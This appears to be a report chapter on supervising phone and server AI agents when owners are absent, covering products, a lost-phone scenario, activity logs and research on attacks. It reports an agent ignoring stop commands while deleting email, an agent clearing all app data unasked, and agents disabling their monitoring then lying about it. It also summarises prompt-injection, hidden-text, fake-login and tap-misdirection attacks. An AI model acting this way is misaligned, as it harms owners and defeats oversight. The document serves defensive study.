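Some server agents act through the owner's online accounts. The owner connects services such as email or a calendar, and signs in to websites in a browser that runs on the server. Google's Gemini Tasks and Anthropic's Claude Duet work this way. They handle many of the same errands as phone agents, mostly without using the phone's apps.

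Other agents operate a cloud phone, a complete Android system that runs on a server. They tap through its apps much as Gemini does on a virtual display. Alibaba's cloud business offers such an agent, and Zhipu, another Chinese company, has run its AutoGLM agent on cloud phones.

### Gemini Tasks

Google introduced this service as Gemini Spark in May 2026 and renamed it in October, according to Steele (2026) in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*. Woodward (2026) announced in November, in *Put Gemini to work for you*, that it was free in six countries and that new features would arrive first in the United States. Woodward, a vice president at Google Labs, had used it when a warning light came on in his minivan. Gemini phoned two dealerships and found an appointment that fitted his calendar.

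An owner can start a task in the Gemini app, on the web and, more recently, by email or text message. Tasks can also start without the owner. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, which describes the earlier paid version, lists three triggers: a set time, an incoming email that matches a filter, and news on a chosen topic.

The email trigger is the riskiest for an absent owner because it lets someone else choose when the agent works and what it reads. An attacker could send a message at 3 a.m. that starts the task and contains a planted instruction. Accepting email only from known senders would make this harder.

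Gemini can use websites through the owner's Chrome browser or a remote one. The owner's browser needs a computer that stays awake. If the owner closes the computer, Gemini may switch to the remote browser, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. The remote browser saves cookies, small files that keep it signed in to websites, so the owner's logins stay on Google's servers between tasks.

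Google designed Gemini to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, changes the owner's data, buys something or submits a web form. As with screen automation, Google doesn't guarantee that Gemini will ask. Steele reports that the owner can also set a budget. A budget protects a sleeping owner better than a stop button, because a $30 limit on a phone charger caps the loss at $30 even if Gemini buys the wrong one.

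Google does not appear to have documented how a confirmation request looks on a locked phone, or whether the owner can answer it without unlocking the phone. The Android app has a "Needs input" tab for waiting tasks, according to iGeeksBlog, but the owner has to open the app to see it. The owner can also supervise the task from a computer signed in to the same account.

If nobody answers, the task may wait. When a website asks for a sign-in, for example, Gemini stops until the owner takes over. Google doesn't give a time limit for this wait. It allows only 15 tasks to run at once, and a scheduled task won't start if 15 are already running. If waiting tasks count towards that limit, an hourly task that gets stuck at a sign-in page every time would block all the others after 15 hours.

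Google also warns owners that they may be unable to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline, so it advises against scheduling sensitive tasks.

### Claude Duet

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an agent for professionals and small-business owners that sends a short brief each morning, watches connected apps during the day, and keeps working when the owner steps away. Anthropic released it in October as a research preview, with a waitlist for paying subscribers in the United States. Grush's *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026* (2026) reports that Duet runs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated on a server, and keeps running if the owner turns off the phone.

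Anthropic keeps passwords away from the language model that runs the agent. When a website needs one, the owner types it into a form in the Claude app, which encrypts it and sends it straight to the browser on the server, and the browser enters it on the site. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*, reports that for connected apps, a separate service adds the sign-in token to each request. The token is a digital key that stands in for the password.

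A planted instruction can't make the model reveal a password, because the model never sees it. But the browser is still signed in, so a misled agent could misuse the owner's mailbox without the password.

Approvals are meant to catch that kind of misuse. Before Duet makes a payment, deletes information or sends a potentially sensitive message, the owner gets a card showing the action, where it will go and what it contains. The card is outside the model, so text on a web page can't get the agent to press "approve". A second automated check, also outside the model, assesses whether the action matches what the owner wanted.

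Duet must get the owner's approval each time it makes a payment or creates an account, even in background routines. Anthropic bars it from trading securities, moving money between bank accounts and using someone else's account, which means the owner can't approve these actions by mistake. The ban matters most when many requests have piled up, such as during a long flight. Anthropic worries that people who get too many requests will start approving them without thinking.

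The owner can consent in advance to sharing some private information. Duet needs explicit consent to share health or financial details, but an instruction to send them can count as that consent. If an owner says "send my test results to Dr Patel" at bedtime, Duet may not have to wait until morning for her consent to share them, though it might still ask her to approve the finished message.

### An agent on a cloud phone

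A cloud phone is useful when a service works only, or works best, through an app. Alibaba Cloud's *MobileAgentSDK for Android* is a guide for developers who want to build an agent of this kind into their own products. Their app starts a task with one line:

`sdk.executeTask("Please help me open settings", 10)`

The number limits how many steps the agent may take, which helps when nobody is watching. If each action counts as one step, an agent that acts every 4 seconds would reach a limit of 50 after 3 minutes and 20 seconds, and its task would end. That would be too late to stop the earlier grocery order, which the agent placed at action 30, but a lower limit might leave an ordinary cart unfinished.

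The guide doesn't cover logins. Apps normally store them on the device where they run, so an owner who wants an agent to shop on a cloud phone would probably have to sign in to the shop there, even if she is already signed in on her own phone. The login then stays on Alibaba's servers for as long as the cloud phone keeps the app's data.

Alibaba's software reports when a task starts, when each step begins and ends, and what the result was. It also streams the agent's written thoughts, such as "Now I will start the Settings app." None of the listed reports is a request for approval. A developer could watch the stream, call `pauseTask` when the agent writes that it is about to pay, and then send the owner a notification. This is a poor substitute for a real approval step, because the pause has to arrive before the agent taps the button and the agent may describe the payment in words the developer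 didn't expect. It would be safer to end the task once the cart is full and let the owner pay by hand.

If the developer builds in a pause, Alibaba Cloud states no limit on how long it can last. The developer also has to decide how the question reaches a locked phone and what to do if nobody replies by morning.

Stopping a task from another device also requires the task's ID, which the `cancelTask` command needs. The software returns this ID to the app that started the task. If that app is on a lost phone and the developer didn't save the ID elsewhere, the owner can't use the command from a laptop. Alibaba Cloud doesn't specify whether a task ends when the app disconnects, so losing the phone may not stop it.

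### What leaves the phone and what stays

A server agent doesn't need the phone's screen or most of the data stored on it. It can't reach photos that the owner never uploaded or codes in a login app. A thief who takes the locked phone doesn't get the running task, because its data, such as a half-full shopping cart, is on a server.

These agents aren't completely separate from the phone. Duet can enter a destination in Google Maps on the phone or record data in Health Connect, Android's store of health information, though Grush found that it can't change system controls. A thief who gets past the lock may also find the agent's app still signed in.

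The drawback is that the server holds credentials for the owner's other services, often for a long time. Anthropic tells developers that Claude requests "offline access" from services that support it, to get a refresh token. An ordinary access token expires, often within hours, but the server can use a refresh token to get a new one without asking the owner to sign in again. The agent needs this to check email overnight, but the server can also keep its access after the owner stops using the phone.

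That access can be broad. According to Anthropic, a connector (its term for a link to another service) gives Claude the same permissions the person has there. If the owner can open ten years of files, the agent may be able to open them too. Someone who broke into the server could also reach many people's accounts at once, while someone who stole a phone would have only one person's.

The phone's controls may not cover tasks that run on a server. For example, revoking Gemini's permission to automate the screen would not stop a server task, because the task doesn't read the phone's screen. A log kept on the phone could also miss the task.

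Companies can also refuse agents that run on a server. Duet works well with Walmart, according to Grush, but Amazon has made clear it isn't interested. Steele reports that Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's agent, and that United Airlines has announced restrictions on AI agents. A server agent may therefore get stuck on a shop's front page while its owner assumes the order is on its way.

### Losing the phone while the agent answers email

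Suppose a baker has told Gemini to write a reply whenever a customer emails about a cake. At 14:00 she leaves her locked phone in a taxi. She notices at 14:20 and reaches her laptop at 15:00. Three customers email her during that hour.

Gemini should ask before sending anything, so she should find three replies waiting for her approval. If it sent one without asking, that reply may have promised a customer a wedding cake for the wrong Saturday, and she can't take it back from the laptop.

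Erasing the phone remotely wouldn't stop the task, and she shouldn't count on a dead battery to stop it either. Google's main guide to Spark says schedules don't run if the device is off, but Google's page on schedules says Spark runs in the cloud and keeps working, so she should assume the task will continue.

Her first problem may be signing in. If Google asks her to confirm the login on the phone she has just lost, she needs a backup code or another device that is already signed in. Anyone who leaves an agent running on a server should set up one of these beforehand.

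Once she is in, she should work through four steps:

1. She opens the task at gemini.google.com and clicks Stop in its text box. This ends the current work, but the next customer's email could start the task again.
2. In the Gemini Spark settings, she turns the service off. This pauses all her tasks and schedules and deletes the logins saved in the remote browser.
3. In her Google Account's list of devices, she signs the lost phone out, so that someone who unlocks it can't turn the service back on or approve the waiting replies.
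4. Before using the service again, she deletes the email schedule. Google resumes paused tasks and schedules automatically when an owner turns Spark back on.

She has to choose the right stop button in the first step. If Gemini is using Chrome on her laptop, Chrome's side panel has another stop button, but it ends only the browsing there. Gemini may carry on in the remote browser or with a different tool.

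If she had set up tasks by text message, she should also ask her mobile network to block the SIM card. Steele explains that Google verifies the phone number during setup, so a thief who moved the card to another phone might be able to text Gemini in her name.

Deleting the remote browser's cookies removes Google's copy of her logins, but a website may still treat the old session as valid. She can use the option to sign out everywhere on sites that matter, such as her flour supplier's. Her task threads and any files Gemini created remain in her account.

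With Duet, she could open claude.ai on the laptop, find the job in the task list and tell Duet to stop. Disconnecting her email there stops both Duet and the ordinary Claude app from accessing it. She can also remove Claude in her email provider's security settings, which should cancel the refresh token. Changing her email password may not cancel it, depending on the provider. Duet's memory may still contain what it has already read, including her customers' names and orders, until she resets it.

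## When the owner could not step in: an incident and experiments

Unlike the baker, who could stop her agent from a laptop after losing her phone, Summer Yue had her phone in hand in February 2026 but had to rush to another computer to stop the agent that was deleting her email. Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Alignment is the field of making AI systems do what people intend.

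### How Yue lost control of her inbox

The agent was OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers and direct through a chat app. Yue ran it on a Mac mini. In posts that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she says she asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it, "don't action until I tell you to."

This routine had worked for weeks on what she called her toy inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session nears that limit, the agent's software compacts it by replacing earlier text with a shorter version. Yue says the agent lost her original instruction during compaction.

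Her screenshots show that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 PM. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

Yue then ran to the Mac mini. She later told the agent that she couldn't get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The agent apologised and said it had saved a rule in its memory to get her approval first. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a chat message, but it only works if the agent follows it.

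This account rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots. PC Gamer said the story might not be real, because she never tried sending the single word "stop", which another user said would have made OpenClaw abort. The damage is also uncertain. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. One of the agent's commands referred to moving emails to the trash, so Yue may have been able to restore some.

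The cause isn't fully settled. Someone suggested that the agent had other instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find, but might have missed one.

Yue noticed and judged the problem quickly, objecting within a minute of asking what was going on. Stopping the agent took longest because her messages failed and she had to get to the Mac, and the harm kept growing in the meantime. If the agent deleted 60 emails a minute, for example, a stop control that worked at 6:01 would have saved 240 more emails than one that worked at 6:05.

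### What the incident means for phones

Yue's phone was only a remote control, so the incident doesn't show that agents running on phones ignore stop commands. Gemini, for instance, puts a "Stop task" button on the phone it is operating.

The incident does show why such a button shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Yue's messages could work only if the agent read and obeyed them, while ending its processes worked regardless. OpenClaw apparently had a command for this too, but the user had to know to send "stop" with no other words. People in a panic are unlikely to remember that, so an agent's software should pause on any message that looks like an order to stop.

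Yue's instruction to wait had a similar weakness because it existed only as text in the agent's session. If she had given the agent permission to read her email but not to delete it, compaction couldn't have removed that limit.

Long phone tasks could have the same problem. An agent working through several hundred steps builds up a long history, and at step 250 it might not pause before a payment even though the owner asked it to at the start. An owner who has gone to work and left the phone at home would also take longer to reach it than Yue, who could get to her computer within minutes.

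### Planted text that an owner could see

Nobody attacked Yue's agent, but phone agents also read text written by strangers, and vendors warn that some of it may contain planted instructions. In *Hijacking JARVIS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often such text misleads phone agents. They tested seven agents on 58 tasks in eight Android apps, with more than 500 attack scenarios. The attacker could only do what ordinary users and sellers do, such as write a post or a product description.

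On average, the agents followed a bare instruction such as "Click here!" in 9.8 percent of cases, and in 28.8 percent when people had carefully written the text to fit the task or look like a system message. Carefully written text worked best at making an agent end its task early, succeeding 43.1 percent of the time.

For a grocery order, ending early is a mild harm, and an owner who was watching could start the agent again.

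These rates are probably out of date. The agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, and even without an attack they completed only about a quarter of the tasks.

In a more serious case, the researchers asked an agent to delete one recipe from a recipe app, but planted a message saying the task was infeasible. The agent concluded that the app was broken and, without asking for confirmation, cleared all of the app's data in the phone's settings, which deleted every recipe.

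An owner watching the screen could probably have prevented this, because the agent had to visibly open the settings, find the app and clear its data. Park and colleagues measured 11 seconds per action on a phone, and at that rate the three actions take 33 seconds. Someone watching would have time to see that deleting one recipe shouldn't involve the settings, but someone who checks every five minutes would probably miss it. Limiting the agent to the recipe app, as Android's Computer Control does, would have protected an absent owner too.

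The planted message would have been harder to recognise because it looked like part of the app. When Liu and colleagues had another AI model check screenshots for suspicious content, it flagged 98.3 percent of attacks that used pop-up windows but only 37.9 percent of those that changed the app's own text. It also flagged 10.3 percent of harmless screens, so a checker like this would regularly interrupt an owner needlessly.

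Training the agent's model helped only partly. Before training, a small model followed planted text in 28 percent of cases. Ordinary training on phone tasks made it better at those tasks but raised this rate to 46 percent. Adding examples of attacks to the training lowered the rate only to 33 percent. The researchers also recommend that agents ask the user before destructive actions such as deleting data.

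### Text that only the agent can see

Watching is much less useful if people can't see the planted text. In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who publishes an app with hidden instructions built in. The owner has to install the app, which gives this attacker more power than a stranger writing a post.

The researchers modified 13 apps and tested five agents with three language models on 546 tasks. Each app contained a harmless decoy button that the hidden text urged the agent to press. The attacker didn't know what the user would ask for and couldn't change the text later. The team ran each task three times and counted an agent as misled if it pressed the decoy in at least two runs. In the running apps, this happened in 67.2 percent of tasks on average.

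The researchers then tested whether people would notice the hidden text. Of 195 participants, 186 looked at screenshots and nine used an altered app on their own phones. None spotted the text unprompted. When told where to look, 37.1 percent of the screenshot group still couldn't see it.

These people weren't supervising an agent, though. An owner who was supervising one could miss the text and still notice the agent press an odd button or open an unexpected page. By then the agent has already acted. The owner can still step in if the button opens a menu, but if it sends a message, the harm is done before the owner can notice anything.

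Li and colleagues varied how much one model reasoned before acting, and the share of misled tasks rose from 43.3 percent at the lowest setting to 79.1 percent at the highest. They suggest that a model that reasons for longer may keep returning to the planted text as if it were evidence. They tested this with only one model in one agent, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent that reasons more is safer to leave alone.

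Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, found similar weaknesses in five agents that control a phone from a connected computer. Their attacker has an app on the phone, in some cases with permissions the owner granted. They ran each of seven attacks 20 times per agent, and every agent was vulnerable to at least six.

One test used text so faint that people are unlikely to see it. Six language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each read it correctly in at least 18 of 20 trials. The text was a harmless phrase, so the test did not measure how often the models would obey hidden instructions.

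In another attack, a malicious app covered WeChat with a fake login page. All five agents typed the user's login details into it in every trial. An owner who was watching might not have stopped the agent, because they would have expected a login page there. Gemini is meant to hand control to the owner at sign-in, but the owner would then have to spot the fake.

Zhang and colleagues warn that hidden text can also keep a confirmation prompt from appearing by making a dangerous action look routine to the agent. They recommend that the action itself determine whether the agent asks for confirmation, so that every payment, for example, triggers a prompt regardless of what the screen shows. A sleeping owner needs this more than one who is watching, because the prompt may be the only thing that stops the payment.

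Some of these attacks exploit the connection between the computer and the phone, so they wouldn't work on Gemini, but hidden text inside an app could affect any agent that reads screenshots. Possible defences include raising the contrast of screenshots so that faint text becomes visible and blurring them so that it disappears. Li and colleagues warn that processing screenshots too much could make an agent worse at its normal tasks.

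### Taps that land in the wrong app

An owner may also see a problem but have no time to stop it, because the screen may change after the agent reads it and before the agent taps. For example, a call might come in just as the agent is about to press "send", and its tap might answer the call instead.

Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mind the Gap* that an attacker can cause this deliberately. The attacker's app is on the phone and has none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous. When the owner asks the agent to use that app, the app waits until the agent is working out its next tap, then brings a different app to the front, so the tap lands on a button there.

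The researchers tested six open-source agents on 15 harmful tasks, such as sending a text message, installing an app or buying something online. When the attack needed only one misdirected tap, it succeeded every time. Two agents carried out all 15 tasks, and the other four carried out at least 10 each.

The average gap between the agent looking at the screen and tapping ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. If the gap is 5 seconds and the screen changes as soon as the agent has looked, an owner who takes 1 second to notice, 3 to understand what is happening and 2 to press stop will be 1 second too late. The malicious app can also wait until just before the tap to change the screen, which leaves the owner almost no time.

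A warning from the targeted app didn't reliably help, because the agent could answer it. In one test, each agent was asked 10 times under each of two conditions whether to delete the selected files. The agents approved the deletion in 1 of 60 trials when the malicious app had first shown something unrelated, and in 34 of 60 when it had first shown a message that made deleting files seem necessary. This is another reason to require a fingerprint, which the agent can't provide.

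Existing defences did little to stop the attack. None of the 67 scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, flagged the malicious app. Restricting an agent to certain apps made the attack more reliable, because the agent treated the unexpected app as an error and returned to the malicious one, which could then misdirect another tap. Computer Control may do better because Android itself enforces its list of approved apps, but Qian and colleagues didn't test it. Agents could also check which app is in front immediately before each tap.

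An absent owner may even make an attack more likely. The researchers point out that a malicious app could use the phone's sensors to guess when nobody is holding it, and attack only then.

### How often people notice an agent's mistakes

Most agent errors involve no attacker, and experiments with people suggest that owners often miss these errors even when they are watching.

In the first of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve employees of a large technology company run three web tasks at once. The participants could watch the browser and take over at any time. One task, adding a pizza to a cart, was close to what phone agents do. Eight of nine completed attempts were correct. In the ninth, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items, but the cart held only two.

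A harder task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer.

In the second study, twelve people judged finished results using three different summaries of the agent's work. They recognised 39 percent of the wrong results when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Many who accepted a wrong result said they did so because the agent's process had looked reasonable.

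Similarly, an owner might approve a cart with the wrong milk because the agent opened the right shop and searched for milk.

In the last study, people judged 73 percent of results correctly with the ordinary display and only 77 percent with a new one. Someone who approved everything would have scored 50 percent, because half of the results were correct. The new display also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong result, raising their average confidence rating from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

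The studies were small, and the last two used research questions, which are harder to check than a shopping cart. But people might miss more errors at home, where nobody has asked them to look for any.

In a larger experiment, the second part of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent while the researchers recorded where they looked and how they used the computer. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a mistake that the available checks didn't reveal. People readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent mistakes while feeling confident, in some cases because they ran only general checks that couldn't have exposed the problem.

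A failed payment on a phone is a visible failure if a message appears saying so, while a delivery booked for the wrong day is a silent one because nothing draws attention to the date, even though it is on the screen.

Live supervision still helps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. In one example, an agent asked to subscribe to a content creator also consented to personalised advertising. When people could watch an agent, override it and let it resume, the agent avoided more of the designs than it did alone, but not all of them. Supervising also narrowed people's attention and added to their mental effort. People working without an agent fell for some of the designs out of habit.

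### What is lost when nobody watches

Suppose an agent gets 10 of every 100 orders wrong, and owners recognise wrong orders as often as people recognised wrong results in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study. Checking every order in time would roughly halve the number of wrong orders that go through, from 10 to about four to six, but it would take a lot of effort. Participants in that study spent between five and nine minutes on each wrong result on average, partly because they were thinking aloud.

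The owner's absence matters most when a mistake is obvious and the harm builds up slowly. Yue saw her agent deleting email and limited the damage, even though her first attempts to stop it failed. If she had been asleep, the agent could have finished the deletions before morning.

The owner's absence matters much less for hidden text and misdirected taps, because an owner who was watching could rarely have prevented the harm. Requiring a fingerprint or limiting what the agent can do would protect owners whether or not they are watching.

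Many owners who are supposed to be supervising an agent don't watch it. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another rarely looked at what the agent was doing "unless it is not working". Locking the phone would change little for them, because they already rely on the agent's failures being obvious.

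## Activity logs in place of watching

An owner who wasn't watching the agent can later check a record of what it did. In May 2026, Google included such records among its safeguards for Gemini Intelligence and promised that Android's Privacy Dashboard would "soon" show which AI assistants had been active in the last 24 hours and which apps they had used. The dashboard, introduced in Android 12, already shows which apps have used permissions such as location. According to Android Authority's *Android will soon show what AI assistants are doing on your phone*, the new view may cover other companies' assistants as well as Gemini.

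### What has reached phones

One UI 9, Samsung's edition of Android 17, includes an "AI Assistant Activity" dashboard and came out on the company's new foldable phones on 22 July (Siddiqui, 2026, *Samsung launches One UI 9 stable*). By late September the update was reaching Galaxy S26 phones in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Galaxy S26’s stable One UI 9 rollout is expanding in the US*).

According to Samsung's *How to use AI assistant activity feature in Galaxy devices* (2026), the owner can open the security settings, pick an assistant and see a list of its activities from the last 24 hours or the last seven days, with the time of each. Tapping an entry shows details, but Samsung doesn't say what they include.

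Samsung's log covers only "eligible" activities, which vary by country and phone, although Samsung promises "comprehensive coverage". Its examples are Gemini adding an entry to a Samsung app, such as Notes or Reminder, and Samsung's own background suggestions. They don't include ordering food in another company's app. An owner therefore can't treat an empty log as proof that the agent did nothing.

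In Samsung's demonstration, Gemini adds a reminder for an evening walk. Samsung tells the owner to open the Reminder app and check that the entry is correct. This is good advice, because the log may show only that Gemini did something in the app.

It is less clear whether Google's own phones have an activity log yet. 9to5Google's *Here's everything new in Android 17 QPR1 Beta 2* describes an activity monitor that Android 17 added to the Privacy Dashboard and that Google renamed from "Agent activity" to "AI assistant activity". But Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* reported on 31 August 2026 that the promised dashboard wasn't out yet. Both could be right if Google added the page before there was much to show on it.

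In the same test version, Android Authority found a separate "Agents" page, still empty, meant to list "agents that can access info or take actions within apps." Google's developer documentation, *AppInteractionManager*, suggests the page's purpose by describing settings screens that list every agent, the apps each one can use, and the agents that can use a particular app. An owner could use such screens to check whether any agent can open her banking app and to withdraw its access, but not to see what the agent did there yesterday.

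In November, Bonggolto reported that the stable version had been released, but Google does not appear to have announced whether that version includes the Agents page or a finished activity history.

### The history an assistant keeps itself

Gemini also keeps its own history, called Gemini Apps Activity. It can include the words of a request, which a list of assistants, apps and times leaves out. An owner who can't remember whether she asked for delivery to her home or her office may find the answer in the saved conversation.

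The owner may no longer have a record of the conversation. According to the digital-rights group EFF, owners can turn off conversation history and delete earlier conversations. That is good for privacy, but someone who borrowed the unlocked phone to order dinner might also be able to delete the request.

### A dinner sent to the wrong address

Suppose an owner asks a phone agent at 18:00 to order her usual noodles and locks the phone a minute later. The restaurant's app offers two saved addresses, her current home at 3 Station Road and the flat she left in March. The agent picks the old flat at 18:04 and places the order at 18:06 without asking her. At 18:45 a courier delivers the food to the flat's new tenant.

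A log with the details Google promised in May would show that the assistant used the restaurant's app around 18:00. It would show exactly the same if the noodles had gone to Station Road, so the owner couldn't find the error by reading it. A more useful entry would need at least six fields:

| Field | Entry for the dinner order |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Order my usual noodles", 18:00 |
| Action | Changed the delivery address, 18:04; placed the order, 18:06 |
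| Values entered | 14 Mill Lane (before: 3 Station Road) |
| Approval | None |
| Lock state | Unlocked by fingerprint at 17:58; locked from 18:01 |
| Result | Restaurant accepted order 5127 for 14 Mill Lane |

This entry might show her the error and who caused it, help her reverse it, or deter someone from misusing the agent.

Only someone who knows that she has moved can spot the error from the address. Software could help by highlighting anything that differs from her last order. An entry that read only "delivery address entered" would look reassuring and hide the mistake.

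Narrowing down the cause takes several fields. The instruction shows that she didn't ask for Mill Lane, and the action shows that the agent changed the address rather than accepting the app's default. The phone was locked at 18:04, so a flatmate couldn't easily have changed it by hand. The remaining explanations are a mistake by the agent or a planted instruction, and the six fields don't show which it was. A screenshot from 18:04 might, unless the planted text was invisible to people, as in Li and colleagues' study.

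To undo the order, she needs the order number and a way to contact the restaurant. She can't use the log to call back a courier, but she can use it to support a refund request. The log also helps if the agent changed her default address, since her next order would go to Mill Lane too. She needs the old address to restore it, which is harder if the log stores only the new one.

Whether a log deters misuse depends on who is misusing the agent. A flatmate might hesitate to order dinner on the owner's account if the log recorded whose fingerprint had unlocked the phone. If it recorded only the assistant, the app and the time, the order would look like one of the owner's. A criminal abroad has little reason to care about a log on the owner's phone. There is also no good reason to expect a log to restrain the agent, which can make a mistake or follow planted text whether or not Android is recording.

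### What Android's code records

Android's source code gives a more exact picture of what Google has considered logging. Liao, in *Merge "Add AppFunctionAccessDatabaseHelper" into main*, added a database of agents' calls to app functions. Android itself fills in four columns:

- the agent's app
- the app it used
- when the call happened
- how long it took

The remaining fields, which the agent can fill in or leave blank, are the reason for the call, a link to the owner's original request, and an identifier that groups related calls.

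This database covers only one of the six fields in the dinner example, the instruction, and only through the link. It has no column for the values entered, the approval, the lock state or the result. It also doesn't record which function was called, so a call that searched for noodles and one that ordered them could leave nearly identical rows.

This was an early version, limited to function calls, and Google may since have added to it. The published interface for Android 17 still includes the reason and the link. An agent can use Google's *AppInteractionAttribution* to attribute an action to a user's request, a task the user scheduled, or something else. The label helps an owner recognise a job she scheduled and forgot, but it can't reveal a planted instruction. In the dinner example, the label "user request" would be accurate even if text in the restaurant's app had made the agent change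 the address.

The link is more promising. According to Google's *AppInteractionAttribution.Builder*, the privacy settings can display it in the "audit history" so that the owner can return to the original request. But the link opens in the agent's own app, so it may not work if someone has deleted the conversation.

The log that Liao's code produces also has some weaknesses as evidence. Each row includes the call's duration, so Android can't write it until the call has ended, and a crash during the call could leave no record of it. If writing the row fails, the code reports an error, but by then the agent has already acted. Android should record the start of an action before allowing it, then add the result.

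Another function deletes every row that involves a particular app, whether that app was the agent or an app the agent used. If Android runs this function when someone uninstalls an app, an owner who removes a suspicious agent would also erase the record of what it did.

### Why the agent shouldn't write its own record

Some log fields, such as the reason for choosing an address, can only come from the agent. But the agent's account of what it did is weak evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

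A more common reason to doubt a log is that the agent made a mistake. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' pizza task, for instance, the agent's log listed an item that wasn't in the cart. An agent can also be wrong about where its tap landed, as in Qian and colleagues' attack, and record a harmless tap in one app when it pressed a button in another.

Android is better placed than the agent to keep an activity log because it tracks which app was in front, whether the phone was locked, and whether someone gave a fingerprint. According to Google, when an agent works through Computer Control, its taps, swipes and typed text also pass through a session that Android runs. Android could therefore log them without relying on the agent's description.

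Raw input isn't enough, though. If the agent had typed "14 Mill Lane", Android could record the words. But in the dinner example the agent tapped a saved address, and Android might record only the position of the tap. The log would also need the label of the button under the tap, taken from the accessibility tree or a screenshot.

Android can't confirm the result either. It can record that the agent pressed "Place order", but only the restaurant can confirm whether it accepted the order and where it will send the food. The best log would therefore combine Android's record of the action with the restaurant's confirmation, and show the agent's explanation separately, labeled as the agent's. If the restaurant doesn't cooperate, the owner can still compare the log with her confirmation email.

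A log on the phone has gaps whoever writes it, since it may miss an agent that runs on a server.

### AOHP: following the data

In *AOHP*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) modified Android's open-source code so that the system tracks private information as an agent uses it. This research version shows how Android could keep a more informative record.

When the agent opens a page containing the owner's address, AOHP replaces the address with a placeholder such as `<home-address:uuid>`, where "uuid" is a unique code. The real address stays in a protected store that the agent can't read. To enter the address in a form, the agent sends a request to a trusted part of the system, which checks the rules, gets the owner's approval where necessary, and fills in the field itself.

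AOHP also attaches a label to the address, and the label stays with it through copying and other changes. This technique, called taint tracking, records where the system found the information, where it ended up, and the steps in between. In the dinner example, the record could show that the address came from the app's saved addresses and went into the delivery form, even if the agent gave a different account.

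The trail would not show that the address was out of date. If the agent saw both saved addresses as `<home-address:...>`, hiding the text might make it harder for it to choose the right one. The owner would still need to see the real address, either when approving the order or when reading the log.

Zhao and colleagues tested AOHP with OpenClaw, the agent that Yue used for her email. They gave it 30 tasks in real apps, such as creating calendar events and sending texts. Its average completion rate was 75.6 percent with AOHP and 54.4 percent on ordinary Android, and the number of tasks it fully solved was 20 and 13, respectively. These results show that AOHP made the agent more capable, but they don't show whether its records helped anyone.

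The security test was much narrower. The researchers built one payment app, marked its sensitive fields for AOHP, and checked five kinds of behaviour, such as whether card numbers stayed hidden and whether payments required consent. AOHP passed all five. Most apps people use don't have these markings, so AOHP would have to guess which fields are private.

Nobody in the evaluation had to find a mistake by reading a trail, so it is still unknown how much AOHP would help an owner do this. The researchers list reviewing such trails among the things future work should improve.

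### Reading the log in time

As with a stop control, the owner has to use a log in time: she must open it, recognise the mistake and fix it while she still can. If the restaurant starts cooking at 18:12 and accepts no cancellations after that, an owner who reads the entry at 18:10 has two minutes to cancel. If she reads it at 19:00, she can only use it to try to get her money back.

Grocery orders allow more time for corrections. Suppose an agent places an order with the wrong address at 20:00 on Monday for delivery at 18:00 on Wednesday, and the shop accepts changes until 06:00 on Wednesday. The owner has 34 hours to correct the address. A log that goes back only 24 hours would stop showing the order at 20:00 on Tuesday, ten hours before the shop's deadline. When the groceries didn't arrive on Wednesday, she would find no record of the order in the log.

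Samsung's seven-day view would still show it. Google promises only 24 hours, which looks short given that it extended the dashboard's history of ordinary app permissions to seven days in 2024, according to Android Authority's *Privacy Dashboard's new 7-day view is not going to wait* (2024). Even a week may be too short if the owner first sees a mistake on a monthly card statement.

Storing the entry for longer doesn't make anyone read it, and few people will open their security settings every evening to look for an old address. After an important action, the phone should send a notification with the key detail, such as "Noodles ordered to 14 Mill Lane". This would reach an owner on the bus at 18:06, but a sleeping owner would still miss it.

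*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for checking an agent's work afterwards. Patil and colleagues started from the view that people usually approve a model's proposed code or action before it runs, even though code is notoriously hard to understand. They argued that it is often much easier to judge an action after seeing its result. To make this safe, they proposed an undo feature, and limits on the damage an action can cause when it can't be undone.

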